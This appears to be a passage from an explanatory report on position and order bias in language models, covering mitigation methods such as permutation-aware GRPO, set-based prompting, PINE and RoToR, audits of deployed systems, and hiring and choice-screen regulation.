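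An earlier test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, in the paper that introduced PriDe, also found no benefit. Telling the model that the options were in random order and that it should consider them fairly raised the imbalance between letters from 5.5 to 6.1 points on MMLU and from 3.3 to 3.9 on science questions. This is probably because the instruction doesn't specify which letters the model favours or by how much, so the model may correct too little, too much or in the wrong direction.

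Changing the labels had a more predictable effect in Padolsey's tests. Labels with no natural sequence reduced the bias by 4 to 7 points, though a noticeable preference often remained. Across the 20 older models, removing labels altogether lowered accuracy on commonsense questions by an average of 7.0 points without worked examples, but raised it by 4.0 points with five examples.

### Scoring each item alone

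If the model sees only one item per call, the order of the items cannot affect their scores. Scoring ten résumés takes ten calls, whereas comparing every pair in both orders takes 90. Padolsey recommends ranking items by scoring each one separately against clear criteria.

A model that scores each item separately can't compare the items directly. Two résumés may both get 4 out of 5 even though a side-by-side comparison would reveal that one lacks a required licence. Coarse scores also produce many ties, and if the software breaks them by list order, position affects the result again. Some exam options, such as "all of the above", make no sense without the other options.

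Hiding the question as well lowers accuracy much more. Liu and colleagues trained a version of their model that processed each option without access to the question or the other options, and only then matched the options to the question. Order no longer mattered, but average accuracy fell from 67.9% to 60.5%. On questions with a negation, such as "which is NOT", it scored 44.4%, compared with 68.0% for the ordinary model. An ordinary judge that scores items alone still has the question, so it should lose less accuracy.

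Liu and colleagues also tested a method that uses separate scores to make a shortlist. The model first scores each option alone, then compares the best ones in every rotation of their order. This eliminated the drop in accuracy and kept average accuracy at 68.5%, but it used 14 to 32 times as many tokens as a single call.

A judge that sees one item at a time can still be affected by the order of the scoring instructions. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) listed the five possible scores in ten balanced orders and found that judges favoured certain positions in the list. Balancing the orders improved agreement with human ratings in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, and all 8 involved the judges with the strongest bias. Padolsey found a similar effect from the order of criteria, with the average score for clarity about 3.5% lower when the judge assessed it last.

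### When two orders disagree

A common rule for comparing two items is to ask the model in both orders, accept the winner if the answers agree, and otherwise record a tie. This prevents position from deciding the winner, but it can leave many comparisons undecided. DeepSeek-V3.1 reversed its verdict in 53% of the summary comparisons described earlier, and this rule would record all of those as ties.

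Some judges may also answer "Equal". *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* distinguishes judges that give this answer in both orders from those that give it in only one. Answering "Equal" in only one order is another form of disagreement. A judge that always answered "Equal" would be consistent but useless, so the paper also counts how often a judge picks the same winner in both orders.

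When the system must choose, it can settle a disagreement with a random draw. Suppose X wins with probability *p* when listed first and *q* when listed second. Its overall chance of winning is then

pq + ½[p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q] = (p + q) / 2

The item has the same chance of being chosen if the software shuffles the two items once and accepts a single answer. In the earlier example, where X won 70% of the time when first and 40% when second, both methods choose X 55% of the time. The second call therefore doesn't make the choice fairer or more accurate, but it does show which decisions changed with the order, so that a person can review them before the system chooses at random.

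## Can the effect be trained away or ruled out by design?

Training can make a model's choices depend much less on order, but it doesn't guarantee that the effect is gone. Changing how a language model processes a list can rule the effect out completely, though this usually makes the model somewhat less accurate or slower.

### Training on shuffled data

The simplest method is to shuffle the options in every training example so that the right answer appears equally often in each position. The model can then score perfectly by recognising the right option in any position, but favouring "A" does not raise its average score.

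Training on different orders gives only approximate invariance, because it treats each order as a separate example and nothing in the network forces its answers to agree across orders. The dense retrievers and Liu and colleagues' decision model, both described earlier, remained sensitive to position after training on balanced data.

Shuffling also does little to remove the preference on questions that the model cannot answer, which is where order matters most. With four options, any guess is right a quarter of the time, so always guessing "B" does no worse in training than guessing at random.

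Training may also fail to carry over to longer lists or new formats. Training on pairs labelled "A" and "B" does not directly teach a model to treat "K" and "L" alike in a list of twelve. Training can cover only a tiny fraction of a long list's possible orders.

### Rewarding the same choice in every order

Zheng and colleagues built their method, permutation-aware GRPO, on a common reinforcement-learning algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization. The ordinary algorithm samples several answers to one prompt, scores them and compares each score with the group's average:

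advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.

Ordinary GRPO treats a question with its options in two different orders as two unrelated prompts. Suppose a model answers "A" eight times in each order, but "A" is right only in the first. The first eight answers each earn +1 and the other eight each earn −1. Each reward equals its group's average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, even though position decided every answer.

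The permutation-aware version pools all sixteen answers. Their average correctness is now 0, so the wrong answers have a negative advantage, and training makes "A" less likely in the second order. For multiple-choice questions, the pool holds 40 answers, eight for each of the four rotations and eight for the reversed list.

The method also adds a reward for consistency:

reward = correctness + λ × consistency

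Both terms are +1 or −1, and λ is normally 1. The formula here omits small terms for length and format. In a comparison of two items, an answer earns the consistency reward if its counterpart in the other order picks the same item. In a multiple-choice question, an answer earns it by matching the most common choice in the whole pool. If two choices tie for most common, no answer earns the reward.

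For a comparison of two items, the average rewards are:

| Behaviour | Correctness | Consistency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in both orders | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Wrong in both orders | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Same place in both orders | 0 | −1 | −1 |

A consistent mistake earns a higher reward than choosing by position. A model that cannot tell which answer is better could always pick the one that comes first alphabetically. It would be right about half the time and earn +1 on average, compared with −1 for always picking the answer shown first. Training may therefore replace an arbitrary rule based on position with one based on content.

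Without the correctness term, a judge that may declare ties could earn the full reward with a useless constant answer, "Equal" every time.

### What the training achieved

The table gives results on two tests in which models judge pairs of answers. Consistency is the percentage of pairs for which the model picks the same answer in both orders.

| Model and test | Consistency, untrained | Consistency, ordinary GRPO | Consistency, permutation-aware | Right in both orders, ordinary GRPO | Right in both orders, permutation-aware |
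|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MT-Bench | 25.2 | 80.6 | 88.0 | 65.4 | 71.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, JudgeBench | 34.8 | 56.1 | 58.3 | 28.2 | 32.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, MT-Bench | 56.3 | 82.5 | 86.4 | 69.3 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, JudgeBench | 45.5 | 62.6 | 70.0 | 34.8 | 45.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, MT-Bench | 83.4 | 90.6 | 91.6 | 73.7 | 74.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, JudgeBench | 62.1 | 74.2 | 75.2 | 45.1 | 43.4 |

Most of the improvement came with ordinary GRPO on reordered prompts. It can reduce position bias whenever the sampled answers to a prompt differ, because the right ones then earn more reward than the others. Training on examples where Llama-3.1-8B's answer had changed with the order also helped both versions.

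Llama's starting consistency of 25.2% makes the effect of training look larger than it was, because the untrained model answered without reasoning while the trained one reasoned first. When the untrained model also reasoned first, its consistency was 68.2%. But the trained model reached 85.5% without reasoning, so training had an effect of its own.

On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the researchers tested all 24 orders of the answer options. Qwen3-8B's most common choice across those orders was right for 43.8% of questions after ordinary GRPO and 56.7% after the permutation-aware version.

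Some results were worse than after ordinary GRPO. Qwen3-32B judged fewer JudgeBench pairs correctly in both orders, and Qwen3-8B's accuracy on RewardBench, another judging test, was 84.4% rather than 86.8%.

The one-point gain to 91.6% on MT-Bench is also weak evidence. Qwen3-32B was right in both orders for 74.8% of pairs and changed its choice for 8.4%. A changed choice can be right in only one of the two orders, so those pairs add at most 4.2 points, and accuracy cannot exceed 79.0%. The paper reports an accuracy of 81.4%, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

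Using five orders worked better than using only the four rotations. Using all 24 orders raised the number of correct majority answers on TinyMMLU's 100 questions from 75 to 77, but took nearly five times as much computation.

Doubling the weight on consistency raised Llama's consistency on MT-Bench only from 88.0% to 88.6% and lowered its accuracy from 77.6% to 76.5%. The method also taught models to handle the kind of reordering used in training, in which letters and positions change together, but consistency on PreferenceBench fell when only one of them changed.

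### Hiding the order from a language model

The order of the input can affect a language model's output through the causal mask and the position encoding. *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues, 2024) introduced set-based prompting, which changes both.

Suppose a question fills positions 1 to 10, and three options of two, four and three tokens follow it. Normally the options take positions 11 to 19. Set-based prompting starts all three at position 11, and the text after them continues at position 15. It also changes the attention mask so that each option's tokens can attend to the question and to earlier tokens in the same option, but not to the other options.

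Reordering the options changes neither a token's position number nor which tokens it attends to. Attention sums the contributions of those tokens, and a sum does not depend on order, so the output is the same for every order, as McIlroy-Young and colleagues prove.

The guarantee does not hold if the options are numbered or lettered in list order, because the labels reveal that order. The researchers instead put each option in quotation marks and compared the probabilities of the options' texts, although adding numbers improved accuracy.

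For every model except Llama 3 8B Instruct, accuracy on commonsense questions stayed within the range that two ordinary orders could produce. On MMLU, the Llama 2 models scored about as well as with a typical order, while Llama 3 scored about as badly as with its worst order. McIlroy-Young and colleagues suggest three reasons for the lower accuracy: the model does less computation, it can't compare options while processing them, and it receives inputs unlike those in its training.

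Newer tests found much larger losses. In *RoToR*, Yoon, Ahn and colleagues (2025) found that Llama-3.1-8B scored 31.6% on MMLU with set-based prompting and 65.5% without it. Their version of the test required the model to answer with a letter, which may explain part of the loss. When the model had to find an answer in a set of documents, its score under set-based prompting fell from 42.5% with 10 documents to 14.1% with 30, while the unmodified model stayed above 50%.

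### Letting the items attend to each other

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, proposed PINE, which keeps the comparison between items. Each document attends to all the others as if it were last in the list. PINE arranges the others by importance, with the most important nearest. It calculates importance from attention without position information. The arrangement therefore depends only on content, and the original order has no effect.

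On the reasoning part of RewardBench, PINE raised Llama-3-70B's accuracy from 78.9% to 87.6%. But the baseline looks suspiciously low. The unmodified model scored 87.8% when the right answer always came first and 80.3% when it always came second, so a random mix should score about 84%. Measured against the average of the two orders, the gain is about 3.5 points for Llama-3-70B and close to zero for Llama-3-8B, but about 6.5 points for Qwen 2.5 72B.

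PINE took about twice as long as ordinary processing for judging and eight times as long with 20 documents. Its guarantee can also fail in practice. Yoon and colleagues found that, with 30 documents, rounding left an average of only 17 distinct importance values. The original order can then settle the ties, which brings back the effect PINE was meant to remove.

The RoToR method sorts the items once, for example alphabetically, and arranges them in a circle. If the sorted order is A, B, C, D, document B attends to the others in the order C, D, A. Items can tie in the sort only if their texts are identical. With 30 documents, RoToR took 43% less time than PINE and scored about 59% with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with about 54% for PINE.

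Sorting removes the influence of the original order, but the result can still depend on an arbitrary choice of sorting rule. Reversing the alphabetical order lowered the 30-document score to about 58%, and sorting by relevance raised it to about 61%. Sorting the options alphabetically before giving them to an unmodified model would also make its answer independent of the original order, with almost no extra computation. But a model that favours the first option would then favour names that begin with "A", and sellers could choose such names to gain an advantage.

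### Losing an order that matters

A model designed to ignore order can't use the information that order sometimes carries. Qwen1.5-7B found the answer among 30 documents 73.1% of the time when the right document came first, and at most 58.6% when it came elsewhere. RoToR, which modifies the model to ignore document order, scored between 57.0% and 62.8% with alphabetical sorting. The unmodified model would therefore do better with a search engine that usually puts the right document first.

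Some exam options, such as "none of the above", also depend on their position. RoToR averaged 62.8% on MMLU with Llama-3.1-8B, below the unmodified model's 65.5%. Yoon and colleagues therefore ran both versions on each question and used the more confident answer, with a bonus of 0.2 for the unmodified model. This raised the average to 65.7% but brought back the dependence on order. Reversing the options lowered the combined system's accuracy by 3.4 points, compared with 3.5 for the unmodified model.

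### Training a model for the new format

Training can recover much of the accuracy that an unfamiliar format costs. Brown and McIlroy (2025), in *Order Independence With Finetuning*, trained two Llama 2 models on MMLU questions in the set-based format. They used this loss, which training tries to reduce:

loss = max(0, m − (p − n))

Here *p* is the average log-probability per token of the right answer, *n* is that of the most likely wrong answer, and *m* is the required margin. The loss reaches zero only when *p* exceeds *n* by at least *m*. After training with this loss, the models' accuracy on commonsense questions they had not trained on was higher than the share they had previously got right in at least one of two ordinary orders. Training with the standard loss, which only makes the right answer more likely, lowered accuracy.

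In *Set-LLM*, Egressy and Stühmer (2025) combined a similar design with further training. Their mask lets the prompt's tokens attend both forwards and backwards, except between options. They show why shared positions are not enough without such a mask. In a set containing "Paris is great" and "London is awful", "great" and "awful" would have the same position, so the model could not tell which city each described.

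The Set-LLM paper tested five base models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Set-LLM matched or beat the ordinary models when the options were randomly ordered. It did much better than them on a stricter test that counts a question as right only if the model answers it correctly in every order tried. A model whose answers don't depend on the order of the options gets the same score on both tests.

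Set-LLM needs high numerical precision. Because computers round sums, adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. Over many layers, these differences can grow enough to change an answer.

### When a control problem is only roughly symmetric

Control agents can also be designed to be exactly order-free, as Tang and Ha's is, but real items are rarely interchangeable. Suppose two machines look identical to an agent, but servicing machine 1 earns 10 and servicing machine 2 earns 6. The agent services one machine per step, and rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step.

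An agent that assumes symmetry averages the two rewards and expects 8 from either machine. Always servicing machine 1 is worth 10 / (1 − 0.99) = 1,000, but the agent estimates 800. The error of 2 per step adds up to 200, and the agent has no reason to choose the better machine.

Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments*, prove a general limit on this error:

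largest error in value ≤ largest one-step error / (1 − γ)

γ is the discount factor, 0.99 in the example. The one-step error covers wrong rewards and wrong predictions of what happens next. An asymmetry in one part of a task can distort estimates elsewhere, because the value of each state depends on the states that follow.

An earlier method relaxed the assumption everywhere at once. In *Leveraging Partial Symmetry for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Shi and colleagues (2024) note that robots are not perfectly interchangeable because of small differences in power supply or build. Their method measures how symmetric the task is and relies on symmetry less as training goes on.

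Chang and colleagues drop the assumption of symmetry only where it fails. They train two networks to predict the result of each action, but require only one to respect the symmetry. Where the predictions differ unusually strongly, a learned gate switches from a symmetric control network to an ordinary one. They designed the gate for choosing actions to switch if any action in the current state breaks the symmetry.

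The experiments tested rotations rather than reordered items. In a grid world without obstacles, the proposed agent performed as well as a strictly symmetric one. With more obstacles, the strictly symmetric agent got much worse, while the proposed agent kept performing well.

Results with simulated robots were mixed. The gated agent did best with a four-legged walker and with a robot arm that had to reach a target position and orientation, where training with strict symmetry was unstable or failed. Strict symmetry gave a better final result in a nearly symmetric swimming task, and an ordinary agent finished slightly ahead with a hopping robot. The extra networks also slow training, and if the symmetry fails almost everywhere, the method has little advantage over ordinary training.

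### Guarantee, cost and generality

The order-free language-model designs require access to the model's attention mask and position encoding, so customers who can only send it prompts cannot use them. The table compares the main approaches.

| Method | Guarantee | Main cost | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled training data | None | Training | Best on lists like those in training |
| Permutation-aware GRPO | None | Training on several orders of each question | Tested on two and four options |
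| Set-based prompting | Exact for unlabelled items, apart from rounding | Accuracy, especially on long lists | Open models, without training |
| PINE | Exact unless importance values tie | Two to eight times the running time | Open models, without training |
| RoToR | Exact for unlabelled items, apart from rounding | Sorting order can still affect the answer | Open models, without training |
| Set-LLM | Exact with high numerical precision | Training and slower arithmetic | Trained separately for each set of questions |
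| Partially equivariant reinforcement learning | None overall | Extra networks and slower training | Tested on rotations, not reordered items |

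## What should an audit of a deployed system check?

An audit of a deployed system should check whether the order of a list changes real decisions, and who gains when it does. It should test the whole system, not just the language model, because other software selects and orders the items that reach the model.

### Where order enters

| List | What often sets the order | Who may gain |
|---|---|---|
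| Search results | Estimated relevance, sometimes payment | Sites near the top |
| Database rows | The order in which staff created the records | The oldest records |
| Names | The alphabet | People and firms with early letters |
| Tool descriptions | The order in which a developer added the tools | The tool added first |
| Job applications | Arrival time | People who saw the advertisement early |
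| Inputs of a control policy | Numbers that somebody assigned at installation | Unknown without a test |

Perhaps nobody chose these orders on purpose. For example, if a database query doesn't specify an order, the database can return the rows in any order, and that order can change after an update.

A cut-off can matter more than any preference inside the model. If 200 people apply and the software passes only the first 50 to the model, the other 150 have no chance, even if the model ignores order.

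### The audit step by step

1. Map the entry points. Print the complete input that reaches the model in several real cases, and trace what set the order of each list in it.
2. Record the order with every decision. The record should also include the labels, the prompt, the model version and settings, and the choice.
3. Replay a random sample of real decisions. Run each one again in the original order, then in reverse and in several random orders, with everything else unchanged.
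4. Report how many outcomes change, how many change even when the order stays the same, and who gains.
5. Repeat the audit after each change to the model, the prompt or the software that builds the list.

Reversing the list leaves an item in the middle where it was, so an audit should test other orders too. It should replay the agent's decisions with stored search results, since a new search may return different items, and with harmless copies of the tools, so that the agent doesn't buy the same product twice.

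An audit of an agent that works in several steps needs two kinds of replay. Repeating one choice from stored data isolates the effect of order on that choice. Repeating the whole task shows whether an early change leads the agent to different searches and a different final result.

Replays are less necessary if the system already shuffles every list and records the order. Because the order is random, the auditor can estimate the average effect of position from the records.

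### A hiring shortlist

The numbers in this example are invented. A company has filled 100 vacancies, each of which had 20 applicants. A language model read the applications in order of arrival and put five people on each shortlist, for a total of 500 places. The auditor replays all 100 decisions.

| Order of the applications | Places for the first ten to apply | Places for the last ten | Places that went to someone else |
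|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival, as used | 325 | 175 | – |
| Arrival, repeated | 323 | 177 | 20 |
| Reversed | 195 | 305 | 160 |
| Random, average | 260 | 240 | 110 |

Repeating the decisions in the same order changes 20 places, so some of the changes in the other rows are due to chance. Reversing the order changes 160 places, or 32% of the total.

The last row shows that arrival order gave the early applicants 65 extra places. With position balanced out, the model still selects them slightly more often, 260 to 240, so their applications may be a little stronger. A report that compared only 325 with 175 would have attributed the whole difference to order.

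The auditor should also look for groups that tend to appear early or late. Arrival order can favour people who are online during working hours, and alphabetical order can favour some ethnic groups over others.

### Why a laboratory score does not settle the matter

A low flip rate on a benchmark doesn't guarantee fair choices in use, where items differ in many ways at once and other irrelevant details, such as the website an item comes from, can influence the model. In their October 2026 study, described earlier, Song and colleagues tested 12 agent models on 4,822 requests to find products, hotels and academic papers. All 12 favoured some websites over others, even at the same place in the list.

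The researchers showed each list of results in every rotation and compared only items that met the same requirements. All 12 models favoured Walmart, but only two favoured Target, a similar shop. Ten favoured Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia.

These comparisons don't show whether the website's name caused the preference, because its items might be better in ways the requirements didn't cover. The researchers therefore swapped the website names and addresses of two items, kept their titles and content fixed, and showed each pair in both orders. In shopping, GPT-5.4-nano chose the same items 19 percentage points more often under the favoured name, and Llama-4-Maverick chose them 65 points more often. The effect in hotel searches was smaller, between 2.5 and 24 points.

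In ordinary records, it is easy to confuse an agent's preference for a website with a preference for a position. If a search engine usually puts Booking.com near the top, an agent that favours the name and an agent that favours the top of the list will make many of the same choices. An audit can test for the effect of position by reordering the results and for the effect of the source by swapping the names.

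A website's name can carry real information, for instance about delivery or refunds, so preferring one website is not always a mistake. But when a product's price was missing, some agents guessed that a favoured shop usually had low prices. Adding the same price to both products reduced the favoured item's share of choices by 3 to 28 points in the five models tested. Telling the models that the website had no connection with the price changed that share by less than 2 points.

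Benchmarks often omit the conditions that an auditor needs to know about. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, a May 2026 review, examined eleven benchmarks that test models on long texts. Two of them, both mainly about finding information, make the position of that information a main variable. Six leave the information wherever it appears in the source documents. None controls the position of a reasoning task, the surrounding text and the total length together.

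The paper's experiment shows why all three matter. Xiaomi's MiMo-v2-Flash was given school maths problems placed in a text of about 64,000 tokens. When the rest of the text was other problems with solutions, it solved 96% of the problems placed at the end but 8% of those in the middle. When the rest was news and encyclopedia articles, it solved 98% at the end and 100% in the middle. A test with only unrelated text would have missed the failure. An assistant that reads one application among many similar ones is closer to the condition in which the model failed.

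Both studies also support repeating the audit after a model change. The newer Qwen and Llama models that Song and colleagues tested had stronger preferences for particular websites than the older ones. MiMo-V2.5-Pro, a newer Xiaomi model, lost 32 points in the middle of the long maths text, compared with 88 for MiMo-v2-Flash. But on science questions in a shorter text, the newer model lost 22 points and the older one lost 6. Each condition had only 50 questions, so the science result is suggestive.

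### What hiring rules cover

New York City's Local Law 144 prohibits employers from using an automated hiring tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) defines the audit in DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor must calculate

impact ratio = selection rate of a category / selection rate of the most selected category

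for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of them. The audit requirements don't mention the order in which a tool receives candidates, and they set no pass mark.

An order effect changes the impact ratio only if some groups tend to come earlier in the list. Suppose that in the invented example women made up 400 of the 1,000 early applicants and 600 of the 1,000 late ones, and that men and women were selected at the same rate within each half. The selection rates would be 23.5% for women and 26.5% for men, a ratio of 0.89. With random orders, the ratio would be 0.98. The audit would detect the gap but would not show that the order contributed to it.

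If each half had equal numbers of men and women, the ratio would be 1.00 in both cases, even though arrival order would still move 65 places. A tool that shortlisted the first five people and ignored their applications could also have a ratio of 1.00.

The rule also requires auditors to use data from the tool's deployment whenever there is enough of it. Such data normally contain each decision in only one order. However, DCWP describes its calculations as a minimum, so an employer can voluntarily add a replay test.

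The law also has limited practical force. City guidance doesn't require employers to act on an audit's result, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", as reported in DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

Colorado's proposed rules deal with the order a tool produces. The state's attorney general filed them in August 2026, with a planned start date of 1 January 2027 (Ogletree Deakins, 2026). Under the proposal, a recruiter who hires from the top of a ranked list would trigger a presumption that the tool influenced the decision, according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*. That could make employers examine a ranking more closely, but it is different from testing whether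 the ranking depends on the order of the applications.

### Random order in software choice screens

Competition regulators have addressed the order of options on screens where people choose a browser or search engine. In its *Commitments* (2009), made to settle a European Commission case, Microsoft agreed to offer Windows users up to 12 browsers. The five most widely used would appear in a new random order each time, so each would come first in about 20% of displays. The rest would also be in random order, but visible only after scrolling.

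Microsoft also had to report regularly on how the screen worked, using measures such as clicks on each browser's links. Even so, the screen was missing from an update to Windows 7 between May 2011 and July 2012, and 15 million users did not see it. The European Commission fined Microsoft €561 million (*Antitrust*, 2013). A company that checks its lists only at launch can miss the same kind of failure.

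Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) proposed a similar design for Google in January 2026. The CMA's *Consultation* (2026) suggests a screen listing about 12 search providers, some chosen for popularity and others at random. Their order "ought to be random", either across the whole list or within each group. This is draft guidance, so Google could use another design if it showed that the design met the requirement itself.

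One search engine asked the CMA to consider keeping Google out of the top places. The CMA hoped random order would make such a ban unnecessary, according to its *Proposed User Choice CR roundtable summary*. Steptoe's *The Tiger Awakes* lists the three requirements that the CMA had imposed on Google by mid-June 2026, and the choice screen was not among them.

One of the three, the CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026), does concern order. It obliges Google to rank unpaid results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including in its generative AI search features. This could make a high rank better evidence of merit, but an agent that always took the first result could still ignore an equally good second one.

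Randomizing the order of options removes an unearned advantage but may not change what people choose. KGI, a research institute at Georgetown University, reports that most studies find choice screens alone have not changed market conditions in Europe (KGI, 2026). Many users already know which search engine they want, so order has little effect on their choice. Order could matter more to an agent choosing between two unfamiliar tools, but the choice-screen rules don't cover lists that only software reads.

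### How many changed decisions are tolerable?

A single acceptable flip rate for every decision would make little sense, because the harm also depends on how much the items differ. Suppose a system compares two items in random order. When position decides, the worse item wins half the time, so the average loss per decision is

loss = ½ × flip rate × difference in merit

A flip rate of 40% between items that differ by 1 point on a 100-point scale lowers the average score of the chosen item by 0.2 points, while a flip rate of 4% between items that differ by 30 points lowers it by 0.6 points.

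When one option is clearly best, the allowed rate of flips should be close to zero. An auditor who wants good evidence that the rate is below 1% needs about 300 such decisions with no flips. If order makes the system choose an unqualified applicant or a tool that can't do the job, even one case deserves an investigation.

For nearly equal items, a high flip rate can be tolerable if each item is equally likely to get the favoured place. A limit on each party's share of the choices is then more useful than a limit on the flip rate. If two suppliers are equally good and the system shuffles their order before each of 1,000 purchases, each should usually receive between 47% and 53% of the orders. A share of 60% would suggest that something other than chance favours one of them.

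A fixed order does more harm when many organisations use the same model. Suppose Adams and Young are equally qualified and apply for the same 20 jobs, and every employer's model picks whichever of two equal candidates is listed first. If every list is alphabetical, Adams gets all 20 jobs. If each employer shuffles its list, each candidate gets ten jobs on average, and the chance that Young gets none is about one in a million.

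A documented random draw is fairer than such a stable preference when the candidates are equal as far as anyone can tell and the result matters to them. Suppose the auditor replays one of the invented vacancies in ten random orders. Three applicants make the shortlist every time, and six others compete for the remaining two places. A person should first compare those six against the requirements of the job. If they still seem equal, a draw gives each of them a one-in-three chance.

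The employer should record who took part, why they counted as equal, how the draw worked and who won. It should also fix the method in advance, since otherwise somebody could repeat the draw until a favourite won.

A stable rule can also be fair if the people affected know it beforehand and can all follow it. For example, an employer could announce that the earlier application wins a tie. The model should still read the applications in random order, and the employer should use arrival time only to settle any remaining ties.
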